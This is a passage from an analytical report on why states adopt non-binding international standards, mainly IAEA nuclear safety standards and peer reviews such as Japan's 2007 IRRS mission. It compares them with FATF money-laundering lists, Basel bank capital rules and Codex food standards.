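Russia is the largest exporter of reactors and often finances them. It does not participate in the OECD's credit agreements, so its lenders have not promised to compare projects with IAEA standards. If lenders' conditions were the main reason for adoption, countries that use Russian financing should adopt the standards less.

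| Country and plant | Russian finance | Main agreement with Russia | Law creating a separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye, Akkuyu | A Russian state company owns the plant and will sell its power | 2010 | 2018 |
| Bangladesh, Rooppur | State loan for about 90 per cent of the cost | 2011 | 2012 |
| Egypt, El Dabaa | State loan for about 85 per cent of the cost | 2015 | 2010 |

Türkiye belongs to the OECD and joined its agreement on export credit terms in 2018, according to the OECD. But the agreement restricts what governments offer when they finance their own exports, not what Türkiye accepts as a buyer.

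All three countries have taken up the standards to some extent. Turkish regulators included the IAEA's Requirements among the rules for licensing Akkuyu, along with Turkish and Russian rules. In October 2026 Bangladesh's regulator allowed the first Rooppur reactor to start a chain reaction. Manab Zamin's *বিদ্যুৎ উৎপাদনে চূড়ান্ত অনুমোদন পেলো রূপপুরের প্রথম ইউনিট* (2026) described this stage as following IAEA guidelines. The World Bank's slides give Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye as examples of countries with the institutions a nuclear programme requires. Belarus also used a Russian loan to build its plant at Ostrovets, to which it invited repeated missions.

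Türkiye offers the best evidence that Russian finance lacked some of EXIM's conditions. When the Turkish Atomic Energy Authority licensed construction of the first Akkuyu reactor in April 2018, it still both promoted and regulated nuclear power, contrary to the IAEA's Requirements. The government created a separate regulator three months later. A lender with EXIM's conditions would probably have wanted that change before committing any money. However, Bangladesh and Egypt had separated the two roles before their reactors received construction licences, so states that use Russian finance do not always make this change late.

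These countries had other reasons to adopt the standards, since all were building their first nuclear power plants and needed expertise and the IAEA's help. Russia also has an interest in the plants' safety, because a serious accident at one of its exported reactors could ruin its sales, and at Akkuyu its own company would bear much of the loss. The comparison therefore suggests that OECD-style conditions are unnecessary for adoption on paper, but it provides much less evidence about how well the standards are enforced.

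Russian finance can also weaken the conditions that other lenders set. In 2000 the EBRD approved a $215 million loan to help Ukraine complete two Soviet-designed reactors. Ukraine turned the loan down the next year, largely because of its conditions on electricity prices, and finished the reactors in 2004 with its own money and Russian help. The EBRD then agreed to lend much less, for safety improvements. African governments may soon have a similar choice. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, says it is discussing large projects with Uganda, Ghana, Ethiopia and Egypt (Bizcommunity, *Eskom sets its sights on building new nuclear capacity in South Africa*).

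### Soviet-designed reactors and EU membership

The EU could offer far more than a loan to the former communist countries that applied to join in the 1990s. After the Chernobyl accident, Western governments had concluded that they could not make two types of Soviet reactor acceptably safe at reasonable cost. These were the Chernobyl type, which Lithuania operated at Ignalina, and the oldest Soviet model of pressurised water reactor, which Bulgaria and Slovakia used. Neither type had a containment building like those at Western plants.

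The EU required all three countries to commit to closing these reactors.

| Country | Joined the EU | Reactors | Closed at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2004 | Two at Ignalina | 2004 and 2009 |
| Slovakia | 2004 | Two at Bohunice | 2006 and 2008 |
| Bulgaria | 2007 | Four at Kozloduy | 2002 (two) and 2006 (two) |

All eight reactors closed on schedule, although closing them was a considerable sacrifice. Ignalina had supplied about 70 per cent of Lithuania's electricity. In a 2008 referendum, about nine in ten voters wanted to keep it running, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off Slovakia's gas, the Slovak government decided to restart the reactor it had just shut, then dropped the plan once the gas returned.

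Both countries were already EU members by then, so the EU could no longer refuse them entry. But the closure dates were legally binding because they were part of the accession treaties, and the EU was paying much of the cost of dismantling the plants. Its support for the three countries came to about €3.8 billion for the years up to 2020.

Armenia's one working reactor, at Metsamor, belongs to the same family as those that Bulgaria and Slovakia closed. The EU offered €100 million towards closing it but did not offer membership, and Armenia kept it running. Armenia also differed from the other two countries in having few other sources of electricity, and it had suffered severe power shortages when it shut the plant between 1989 and 1995. The World Bank's slides now list Armenia among possible clients for extending the lives of existing plants.

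The EU also pressed candidates to improve their newer Soviet-designed reactors. In 2001 it gave each candidate a list of recommendations on nuclear safety and checked progress the following year. Reactors in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria stayed open after extensive upgrades.

The EU's conditions were among the strongest in the history of nuclear power, but they are only indirect evidence about the IAEA's standards. The EU had no binding safety rules for reactors at the time, so its experts relied on Western regulators' practice as well as IAEA documents. Bulgaria also had to close two of the Kozloduy reactors even though a 2002 IAEA mission had reported favourably on the improvements to them.

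### Changes in documents and changes in practice

The EU could easily tell whether a country had kept its promise to close a reactor, because a closed reactor stops producing electricity. It is harder for a bank to check that a regulator is independent. The bank can read the law that created the regulator, but it cannot tell from the law whether inspectors dare to stop work when a minister wants the plant finished.

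Much of Ex-Im Bank's old checklist consisted of documents: a legal code, a site report, a safety analysis, and an impact assessment. Some items required physical work, such as the monitoring station and the safety systems in the design. For others, such as having enough trained staff, the bank accepted evidence that the plant would meet the requirement later. This was reasonable, since nobody employs a full operating crew years before start-up, but it meant the bank had to decide on the loan before it could see whether the plant had the staff it needed.

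A lender's power also declines over time. It can refuse the loan before the final decision and hold back the next payment during construction. Once it has paid out everything, its main remedy is to demand early repayment, which could bankrupt the borrower. Shutting the plant would also stop the income that repays the debt. A lender may therefore be reluctant to start a dispute over weak inspections in the tenth year of operation, when the plant's safety depends heavily on good ones.

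Rooppur is about to enter that stage. Its first reactor supplied electricity to the grid on 17 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026), and nearly all the money for it has presumably been spent. The Daily Star's *Rooppur's next challenge* (2026) argued in July that regulatory capacity would now be crucial to the plant's long-term safety. Bangladesh's own inspectors will have to oversee the plant, whatever Russia asked for when it made the loan.

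Few lenders employ people who could judge those inspectors, so Ex-Im Bank's guidelines required the bank to use the IAEA's report on a country's regulator, if there was one, in its own assessment.

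## Peer review of regulators and plants

The reports that Ex-Im Bank's guidelines relied on come from peer review missions, which are visits by foreign experts. The IAEA offers about a dozen kinds, on subjects from earthquake hazards to ageing reactors. The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines regulators, and the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme examines working power plants. Neither can order changes. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as a way for regulators to learn from each other, not an inspection or audit.

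### From invitation to follow-up

An IRRS mission begins with a government's request, which also sets the scope. The regulator then assesses itself against the IAEA's standards by answering a questionnaire, using software the agency supplies. One update to the software cut the number of questions by 75 per cent, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Japan's 2007 review shows how long the preparation can take. Japanese officials discussed the mission with the Agency in May 2006. In February 2007 a team of five spent four days in Tokyo checking the self-assessment and choosing the issues to examine. The full team, with ten senior regulators from nine countries, came for six days in June. They interviewed officials, read documents and watched an inspection at a power plant. The Agency issued the final report in December.

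Reviewers sort their findings into three grades. A recommendation means the country falls short of something the standards require. A suggestion proposes an improvement where the country already meets the requirement, or nearly does. A good practice is something other countries might copy. Next to each finding, the reviewers print the paragraph of the standard they relied on. The Agency warns readers not to compare countries by counting findings.

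Governments can invite a follow-up mission, usually two to four years later, to check what has changed. The follow-up team closes a finding if the work is complete or if the team has seen enough progress to trust the regulator to finish, and otherwise leaves it open.

Jordan is now partway through this process. It has a research reactor and is considering small modular reactors for electricity. In November 2026, twelve experts from twelve countries and three IAEA staff finished reviewing its Energy and Minerals Regulatory Commission (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework*, 2026). They praised seven areas, including the commission's commitment to international peer review, and listed four for improvement. One was the consistency and effectiveness of its main regulatory work, which is too general to show where Jordan falls short. The full report, due in about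 three months, should be more specific.

OSART missions follow similar steps, but the team observes staff at work inside a plant. The first team visited South Korea's Kori plant in August 1983. In November 2026, experts from eight countries completed a 16-day visit to unit 2 of the neighbouring Shin Kori plant. They recommended better industrial safety arrangements and tighter control of radioactive contamination, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026). These recommendations go mainly to the plant's operator, so OSART has less direct influence than IRRS on a state's rules.

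### How many states the missions reach

The IAEA carried out more than eighty IRRS missions, including follow-ups, between 2006 and 2016, according to its *IRRS Worldwide*. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA counted six full missions and two follow-ups. One of the six examined the IAEA's own system for regulating radiation safety, so seven of the eight visits went to states. The IAEA also counted four OSART missions and six follow-ups. Its *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists one more, to Russia's Novovoronezh plant in January 2025.

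At least 80 of the Agency's roughly 180 members have probably never had an IRRS mission. This is a rough estimate, because there appears to be no published count. At seven or eight visits a year, the Agency would have made about 150 by the end of 2026. If a third were follow-ups, about 100 were full missions, and some countries have had more than one, so fewer than 100 members have probably been reviewed.

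The share of reports that reach the public is also uncertain. Of twelve consecutive entries in the IAEA's calendar, covering many kinds of mission, four had a downloadable report. These included an IRRS mission to Latvia and an OSART mission to Penly in France, but none of the technical reviews of plants in Armenia and Slovakia. The sample is tiny, and some of the other reports may have been unfinished. National regulators also publish reports themselves. Lithuania's regulator, VATESI, posted its own in July 2026, two months after the visit (*Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published*, 2026).

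The Agency also does not seem to publish an overall share of IRRS findings closed at follow-up. The evidence comes from single missions and is usually favourable. In March 2026, for example, a follow-up team found that Belgium had addressed the recommendations and suggestions of a 2023 mission (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*). Even a complete figure would overstate how often governments act on findings, because those that ignore them have little reason to invite the reviewers back.

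### Review meetings under the Convention

States that join the Convention on Nuclear Safety agree to a separate review by the other parties, normally every three years. The NRC calls the treaty an "incentive instrument" that depends on the parties' common interest in safety. Each party writes a national report, answers written questions from the others, and presents the report to a group of countries. The report should explain what the party has done about findings from earlier meetings and peer review missions, so a government that ignores an IRRS recommendation may have to answer questions about it.

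The tenth review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. Parties had submitted 5,481 written questions on 85 national reports, or about 64 per report, according to the Convention's summary. The reporting countries answered 96 per cent of them on time and left only 79 unanswered. But a third of the parties asked no questions, eleven stayed away from the meeting, and eight attended without presenting their reports.

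The country groups identified 164 challenges, meaning difficult problems a party still has to solve, and made 57 suggestions. They also recorded 207 areas of good performance and 22 good practices. Switzerland's results were typical in tone. Its regulator, ENSI (2026), reported four areas of good performance and one challenge, which was to keep enough technical expertise in the long term.

Each group agrees its conclusions by consensus, and the country under review belongs to the group, so the conclusions are unlikely to include harsh criticism. The groups also used different evaluation methods, despite sharing checklists. At the time of the meeting, only twelve parties' national reports were on the IAEA's website. The others were to follow 90 days later, except any whose party objected.

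The meeting could do little about the most serious case before it. Ukraine said it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in armed conflict. Russia has occupied the installation, the Zaporizhzhia plant, since 2022. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said Russia's presence prevented Ukrainian regulators from exercising control.

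### How a review might lead to adoption

The simplest way peer review encourages adoption is by assessing regulators against the IAEA's standards. A regulator may have its own rules and see no reason to change them, but it has to compare them with the IAEA's in the questionnaire, and the reviewers cite the IAEA's text in every finding. In 2007 the review team in Japan suggested that the regulator take proper account of current IAEA standards, especially in the documents that summarise the safety case for each plant. A government that invites a mission therefore has to explain how it departs from the standards, even if it has never adopted them.

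Officials may also correct weaknesses before the reviewers arrive. Japanese officials organised themselves into eight teams for the preparatory visit, one for each subject, and sent a large set of documents in advance. Some of the reviewers' later advice concerned problems the regulator was already working on. Preparation could be the most important effect of peer review, but it is hard to measure because weaknesses that officials correct beforehand do not appear in the report. It could also encourage adoption only on paper, since a new procedure is quicker to write than to put into practice.

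Findings can strengthen a regulator in disputes with its own government, but only if the government listens. A regulator that asks for more staff may look self-interested, so the request is more convincing when it comes from foreign experts, who have no stake in its budget. A small example is the 2024 review of the IAEA's own safety regulator, in which the team recommended that the Agency check whether its regulator had enough money and people and consider formal guarantees of independence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024). The Swiss regulator could use the challenge about expertise in the same way.

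Publishing the missions' reports can embarrass a government, and Lithuania tried to embarrass Belarus by quoting their recommendations. But governments also quote the praise. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) stated that the latest IRRS mission had observed "a highly independent regulator". When a report contains both criticism and praise, each side can quote the parts that suit it, and most journalists and voters read only the press release. Publication probably works best when an opponent has the time and expertise to read the whole report.

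### What reviewers told Japan in 2007

Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), set up in 2001. It was attached to the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Both the ministry and the energy agency promoted nuclear power, and the minister signed reactor licences. The IAEA's Requirements called for a regulator "effectively independent" of bodies that promote nuclear technology.

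The 2007 team, led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, described this arrangement accurately and approved it. It concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency, and suggested only that the law could reflect this more clearly. It noted that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion. The conclusion covered only the energy agency, although the team had written that the ministry above it also promoted nuclear power.

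The review team was more critical on other points. It recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that checked NISA's licensing work and also wrote safety guides. Events at foreign plants had usually led to no countermeasures in Japan, so the team recommended that NISA make sure operators learned from such events.

The team also found that Japan had no legal rules for accidents worse than those its plants were designed to withstand, because the authorities considered the plants safe enough. Operators prepared for such accidents voluntarily, at NISA's strong request. In response, the reviewers only suggested that NISA continue developing a systematic approach.

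NISA did not have to act on any of the mission's advice. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan later criticised the mission for its limited scope and noted that the government had not applied for a follow-up. It contrasted this with Sweden, where the head of the regulator responded to an incident at the Barsebäck plant by seeking an outside review of the regulator's competence, then acted on the advice.

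Japanese officials knew the standards, so ignorance does not explain Japan's inaction. A NISA deputy director general sat on the IAEA's Commission on Safety Standards, and Japanese agencies met regularly to discuss drafts. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a government inquiry into the accident found that Japan treated the standards as a reference for its own regulation. In 2009 the IAEA published a guide on managing severe accidents through the system Japan had helped to run, but Japanese operators' preparations for such accidents remained voluntary.

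### The accident and the new regulator

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. Less than four years earlier, the IAEA had published a finding that Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was effectively independent. An IAEA team visited Japan in May 2011. *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (The Japan Times, 2011) explained that by June the government was planning to separate NISA from METI in response to the IAEA's call for a more independent regulator.

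In 2012 parliament's commission of inquiry went much further than either team. After 900 hours of hearings, it called the relationship between NISA and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, "regulatory capture". According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, NISA had in effect let the company regulate itself, and regulators asked operators what they wanted before introducing new rules. The commission also found that regulators had known the plant needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines but had left the operator to decide what to do, Scientific American reported.

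In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which sat outside the ministry and also took over the work of the Nuclear Safety Commission. An IRRS team visited in January 2016. It praised the speed of the reform and the NRA's inclusion of the accident's lessons in its rules, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator*, but it also wanted stronger inspections and more competent staff. According to the Associated Press' *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had also raised the inspection problem and that Japan had never acted on it.

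This time Japan acted, amending its law in 2017. Nuclear Engineering International reported that when reviewers returned in January 2020, they found a new inspection programme that let inspectors enter nuclear facilities unannounced at any time. The programme took full effect only in April, so the team credited Japan with new powers before inspectors had fully used them. The team's leader, Ramzi Jammal, told the IAEA that putting the programme into practice remained a challenge.

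Another full review followed in early 2026. The Nuclear Regulation Authority posted the report on its website within a week of receiving it (NRA, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026).

| Subject | The 2007 mission | Before the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Judged adequate; clearer law suggested | NISA stayed under METI | Separate regulator from 2012 |
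| Overlapping regulators | Recommended clearer roles | Both bodies remained | NRA replaced both |
| Severe accidents | Suggested further work | Operators' measures stayed voluntary | Binding rules from 2013 |
| Inspections | Raised the problem | No action | Raised again in 2016; new powers by 2020 |

### What penalties would have added

Inspections provide the most useful comparison in the table because reviewers raised the same problem twice and only the second attempt succeeded. The method of review had changed little by then, but the regulator and the politics were different. NISA operated under a ministry that wanted reactors running, whereas the NRA had to win back the public's trust, and its chairman immediately accepted the criticism. The 2016 review may still have mattered by giving the NRA an outside argument for a law that only parliament could pass. But the Japanese case suggests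 that peer review helps mainly when the government already wants to improve.

A penalty for ignoring recommendations might have forced Japan to deal with inspections sooner. It would not have made NISA independent, because the reviewers had found no breach on that point. Penalties can enforce only the criticisms that reviewers write down, and reviewers might write fewer if each one could cost a colleague's country money. Officials would also be less frank in their self-assessments. The 2007 team learned about earlier cover-ups and falsified data partly because Japanese officials discussed them openly.

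Nobody can say whether stricter reviewers would have prevented the disaster. The plant needed better protection against a tsunami, and the 2007 mission did not examine the sea defences at Fukushima. However, a report that called NISA dependent on the ministry would have given critics in Japan something to cite, whereas the actual report gave NISA's defenders better material to quote. Even the IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, written after the accident, mentions the 2007 mission's praise for the way Japan kept updating its laws.

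### Whether reviewers visit the states that need them

Governments choose whether to invite an IRRS mission, so the reviewed states may simply be the more diligent ones, and comparing them with unreviewed states could make reviews look more effective than they are. Suppose that 50 of 100 states are diligent and correct 80 per cent of their weaknesses without a review, while the other 50 correct 30 per cent. If 40 of the diligent states and 10 of the others invite reviewers, and the reviews have no effect, the reviewed states will still correct 70 per cent of their weaknesses on average, compared with 40 per cent for the unreviewed states.

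Following one country over time avoids part of this problem. If reviews matter, a country should change more on the points its reviewers raised than on comparable points they missed. Japan's new inspection powers fit that pattern. But reviewers tend to raise problems that officials have already admitted in their self-assessments, and officials may admit the ones they intend to fix anyway. A fairer test would compare how much a country changed on weaknesses its regulator reported with how much it changed on those the reviewers found themselves. There appears to be no published study of this kind across many missions.

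Japan's case also shows that not every state that invites reviewers is diligent. NISA volunteered for one of the earliest IRRS missions, cooperated fully, and impressed the team with its openness. A confident regulator may invite a review because it expects praise.

### Compulsory review in the European Union

EU law leaves member states much less choice about peer review. The 2009 Nuclear Safety Directive requires each state to assess its regulatory system at least every ten years and invite an international review of it. Most use IRRS for the review. In 2014, after Fukushima, the EU amended the directive to add joint reviews of a single technical subject at least every six years.

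In these topical reviews, each country assesses its own plants, experts from the other countries examine the results, and each country then follows up the findings. The first round, on ageing reactors, involved 16 member states as well as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, according to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group's *Topical Peer Reviews*. Reviewers, other experts and members of the public submitted over 2,300 questions, or about 120 per country. That is nearly twice the average at the Convention's 2026 meeting, which covered all of nuclear safety rather than one subject. The second round, on fire protection, ended in 2025, and a third will run from 2027 to 2031.

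The duty seems to increase the number of reviews. Three of the seven IRRS visits to states in the year to June 2025 were to EU countries (Bulgaria, Latvia and Spain), although the EU has only 27 of the IAEA's roughly 180 members. But seven visits are too few to prove much, and EU countries also received nine of the ten OSART missions that the Agency counted in the same period, although the directive does not require those missions. European governments and operators evidently also invite reviewers for other reasons, perhaps because they are used to it or their neighbours expect it.

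Even in the EU, reviewers' recommendations are not legally binding, although the European Commission can take a government to court for failing to hold a review. The member states also choose the subjects of topical reviews together, so they could avoid an awkward one. Because every EU country must hold these reviews and follow binding safety rules, it is difficult to tell how much safer the reviews themselves have made European plants.

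### Iran, outside the Convention

Iran is the only country that operates a power reactor without belonging to the Convention, so it has no duty to write a national report on Bushehr or answer other countries' questions. But it has accepted voluntary reviews. An IRRS team examined its regulator in 2010, before the reactor started, and an OSART team visited the plant in 2018.

In September 2026, after another country raised concerns about the Bushehr plant, Iran told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the plant met all safety standards and that responsibility for nuclear safety rested exclusively with each state. It again invited other Persian Gulf countries to visit and hear about the plant's safety (Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna, *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). It also condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and 2026, and argued that sanctions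 made accidents more likely by restricting cooperation.

Iran's neighbours would get less from a briefing at the plant than from Iran joining the Convention. As a party, Iran would have to report on Bushehr in writing every three years, and its neighbours could question the report in detail, but they might not do so. All seven other countries on the Gulf are parties to the Convention, and four of them (Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar) put no written questions to anyone before the 2026 meeting.

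## Evidence from banking, money-laundering and food standards

Most nuclear cases involve several drivers at once, and too few countries have power reactors for statistical analysis to separate their effects. International standards on money laundering, banking and food are also non-binding, but far more states have had to decide whether to follow them, and one driver stands out in each field.

### The money-laundering lists

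The Group of Seven (G7) leading economies set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. Its 40 recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. About 40 members write the recommendations, and nine regional bodies extend them to more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

Foreign experts review each country, much as they do for the IAEA, but countries in the network agree in advance to regular reviews, and the reports are made public. The team first compares the country's laws with the recommendations, then visits to find out whether police, prosecutors and banks apply them. A country with serious weaknesses risks being put on one of two lists.

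The "grey list" names countries that have promised to correct their weaknesses by a deadline. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 in June, including Kenya, Kuwait and Vietnam. In October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The "black list" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to make extra checks on business with Myanmar.

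Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. Zerden (2022) points out in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* that the FATF does not require banks to restrict business with most listed countries, and that banks do so on their own initiative. A bank in a small country usually makes payments abroad through an account at a large foreign bank, known as its correspondent. The correspondent has to check whose money it is handling, and mistakes can lead to large fines, such as the $1.9 billion the US government fined HSBC in 2012. If a listing means more checks on an account that earns little in fees, the correspondent may close it.

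Exporters can then lose access to letters of credit, in which the buyer's bank guarantees payment. *International Financial Regulation and Disruptions to International Trade* (Morse 2019) cites a 2015 World Bank survey in which 75 per cent of large global banks said they had withdrawn from correspondent relationships. The lists may have been one reason, but banks also faced new capital rules and heavier fines.

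### What a listing costs

Researchers disagree about how much money countries listed by the FATF lose. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that international banks had moved resources away from these countries. Other researchers repeated the analysis with many more countries and found no clear effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) then used the exact dates of the FATF's announcements and found an effect.

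| Analysis | Data | Estimated effect of a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | Quarterly bank data, 2010–2015: 656 observations from ten countries | Banks' cross-border liabilities fall by about 14 per cent |
| Repeat with more countries | The same kind of data: 2,680 observations from 135 countries | A fall of 2 to 3 per cent, which could be chance |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking, capital-flow and currency data | Inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |

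Morse's sample was small because most listed countries lacked figures for other economic conditions in the model, such as debt and interest rates. When the later researchers left those conditions out, the result for the original ten countries barely changed, but the effect nearly vanished in the larger group. They also found no reliable effect on portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. However, when they used a method better suited to countries that join the list at different times, the margin of error ran from a fall of about 35 per cent to a rise of about 26 per cent, which is wide enough to include Morse's figure.

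Lagarda and Verastegui's approach is more convincing because it compares money flows just before and just after publication, which helps separate the effect of the list from the effect of the bad news that put the country on it. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, the estimate implies that inflows fall by $130 million to $260 million each quarter. The losses fell mainly on developing and emerging economies and on those more open to trade and foreign capital. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflow returned after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

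Morse's draft on trade associates the FATF's lists with a 41 per cent drop in exports in one passage and a 53 per cent drop in another, concentrated in countries where foreign firms have little confidence in contracts. Losses that large would be ruinous, and they are hard to reconcile with the modest changes in bank flows.

Interviews with people who advise banks suggest why the effect might be small. A large bank may screen customers against hundreds of lists and buy detailed files on individual clients, which are more informative about a particular payment than a country-wide rating. The standard questionnaire that big banks send to prospective correspondents has 107 questions, of which nine mention the FATF but none covers its lists.

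### Laws passed for fear of the list

Governments have still reacted strongly to the threat of being listed. One official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect was like "a gun to the head". Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Much of the pressure on governments was domestic. In Thailand and the Philippines, according to Zerden, local banks that faced extra scrutiny abroad lobbied for new legislation.

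The researchers who repeated Morse's analysis concluded that belief in the lists' power was enough to make governments pass laws, even if that power was largely a myth. In the condition for adoption, M should therefore be the market access a government expects to lose, which may be more than banks would actually take away.

Sharman asked why so many developing countries adopted the same money-laundering rules when there was little evidence that the rules worked. In a 2008 article, he argued that some countries gave in to threats, some copied respectable states, and others feared losing business to rivals that had already adopted the rules. He thought learning had little to do with it. His evidence came mainly from interviews and case studies, which are good for identifying motives but cannot show how common each one was.

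Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, is an extreme case. In the 1990s it licensed hundreds of offshore banks that existed only on paper. The FATF listed it in 2000 and called for countermeasures the next year. Nauru then abolished the offshore banks, which helped other countries. It also passed a full set of money-laundering laws, but these were of doubtful use to Nauru because by the mid-2000s it had no working commercial bank to apply them to. The United States was separately pressing Nauru, so the FATF's actions do not fully explain the changes.

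### How much of this stayed on paper

The texts of national laws changed quickly. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states comply fully or largely with the recommendation to criminalise money laundering.

Enforcement is much weaker. Nearly 70 per cent of the jurisdictions the FATF assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*. Countries with few terrorists will have few such trials, but that probably explains only part of the figure, because the FATF is supposed to allow for differences in risk.

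International rules require firms that set up companies to identify their customers. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms do this in practice. Posing as customers, they emailed about 3,700 such firms in more than 180 countries and asked for a company that would hide its owner. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they asked for none. Mentioning the FATF's rules in the email made no significant difference.

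Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. This counts against the idea that states under threat adopt standards without following them, because tax havens had faced more pressure than almost anywhere else. Nershi also names wealthy countries among the worst at screening bank customers. The lists posed the least threat to the states that wrote the recommendations.

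Pressure to comply does not provide the necessary money and staff, however. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, found that a country's wealth and size explained most of the variation in compliance. They suggest that the fixed costs of compliance are too high for small or poor countries. A nuclear regulator without staff to carry out inspections faces the same difficulty.

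Nobody has shown that the whole effort against money laundering reduces crime. Zerden notes that Morse's book leaves the question open, and criminals can move their money into cryptocurrencies or informal transfer networks instead of banks.

### Bank capital rules outside the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consists of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its best-known standards set how much capital a bank needs. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the first version, Basel I (1988), a bank needed capital worth 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Suppose a bank has $100 million in business loans, which count in full, $50 million in mortgages, which count at half, and $30 million in its own government's bonds, which count as zero. Its risk-weighted assets are $125 million, so it needs $10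 million of capital.

Basel II (2004) let banks use credit ratings or their own statistical models instead of Basel I's simple risk weights. Basel III, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, required banks to hold more and better capital and a stock of assets they could sell quickly.

The Basel Committee wrote all three Basel accords for large international banks in its members' countries, and it has no legal authority. Yet almost every country with active international banks eventually adopted Basel I, according to Morse. Later versions have spread well beyond the Committee's members too. In 2018 the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors, reviewed how 100 jurisdictions were applying the Basel framework. The spread of the newest rules outside the Committee is harder to judge, because the Committee's progress reports cover mainly its members.

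Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz examined this spread in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (2017). They used the Institute's surveys, which divide Basel II into ten components and record which ones each country has adopted. Many countries outside the Committee had adopted some components but not others, and those with larger and more international banking sectors tended to adopt more. Regulators generally preferred the simpler methods to those that let banks use their own models, because supervisors need specialists to check those models.

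Demands from lenders explain little of this, because the IMF and the World Bank assess countries against the Committee's general principles for good supervision, which do not require Basel II or III. Reputation seems to matter more. A government can use Basel III to advertise its banks as sound to investors who will not read its regulations. A local bank that wants to open branches abroad needs the foreign supervisor to trust its home regulator, and foreign banks find it convenient to work under rules they already know. In a second article, from 2019, Jones and Zeitz found that financial ties between countries influenced regulators' choices, which fits these explanations.

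Jones later edited a collection of case studies, *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), covering ten countries and the West African Economic and Monetary Union. Rwanda adopted ambitious rules for its small banking sector because its leaders wanted to turn Kigali into a financial centre. Ethiopia, which at the time barred foreign banks and steered credit to its own development projects, had little need to impress investors and largely ignored Basel II and III. Both cases fit the explanation that governments adopt the standards to impress investors. The West African union is an exception, since the IMF did much to push it towards Basel standards.

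Several governments in these studies changed their written rules more than they changed how their banks operate. The chapter on Angola takes its title from a Portuguese expression for things done for show, "for the English to see". Adoption can change little even when a regulator is sincere. Basel II's standard method gives loans to companies with good credit ratings a lower risk weight, but in many poor countries hardly any company has a rating. A loan to an unrated company generally counts in full, as it did under Basel I.

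Andrew Walter described the same problem in East Asia after the financial crisis of 1997–98 and called it "mock compliance". Governments in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand promised to follow international financial standards. Walter found mock compliance most likely where a standard was expensive for private firms and outsiders could not easily see whether anyone followed it.

### Food standards and the trade agreements

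The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies created in the early 1960s, publishes limits for pesticide residues, additives and contaminants in food. During the Commission's first three decades, governments could formally accept a Codex standard, but few did so consistently. From 1995, two agreements of the new World Trade Organization (WTO) gave governments a legal reason to follow the standards, although the standards remained non-binding.

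The first, on food safety and on animal and plant health, names Codex as the source of international food safety standards. It gives a government three options:

- **Conform to Codex.** WTO judges then presume that the rule is lawful, and a country that challenges it has to overcome that presumption.
- **Base the rule on Codex without copying it.** The government keeps some freedom but loses the presumption.
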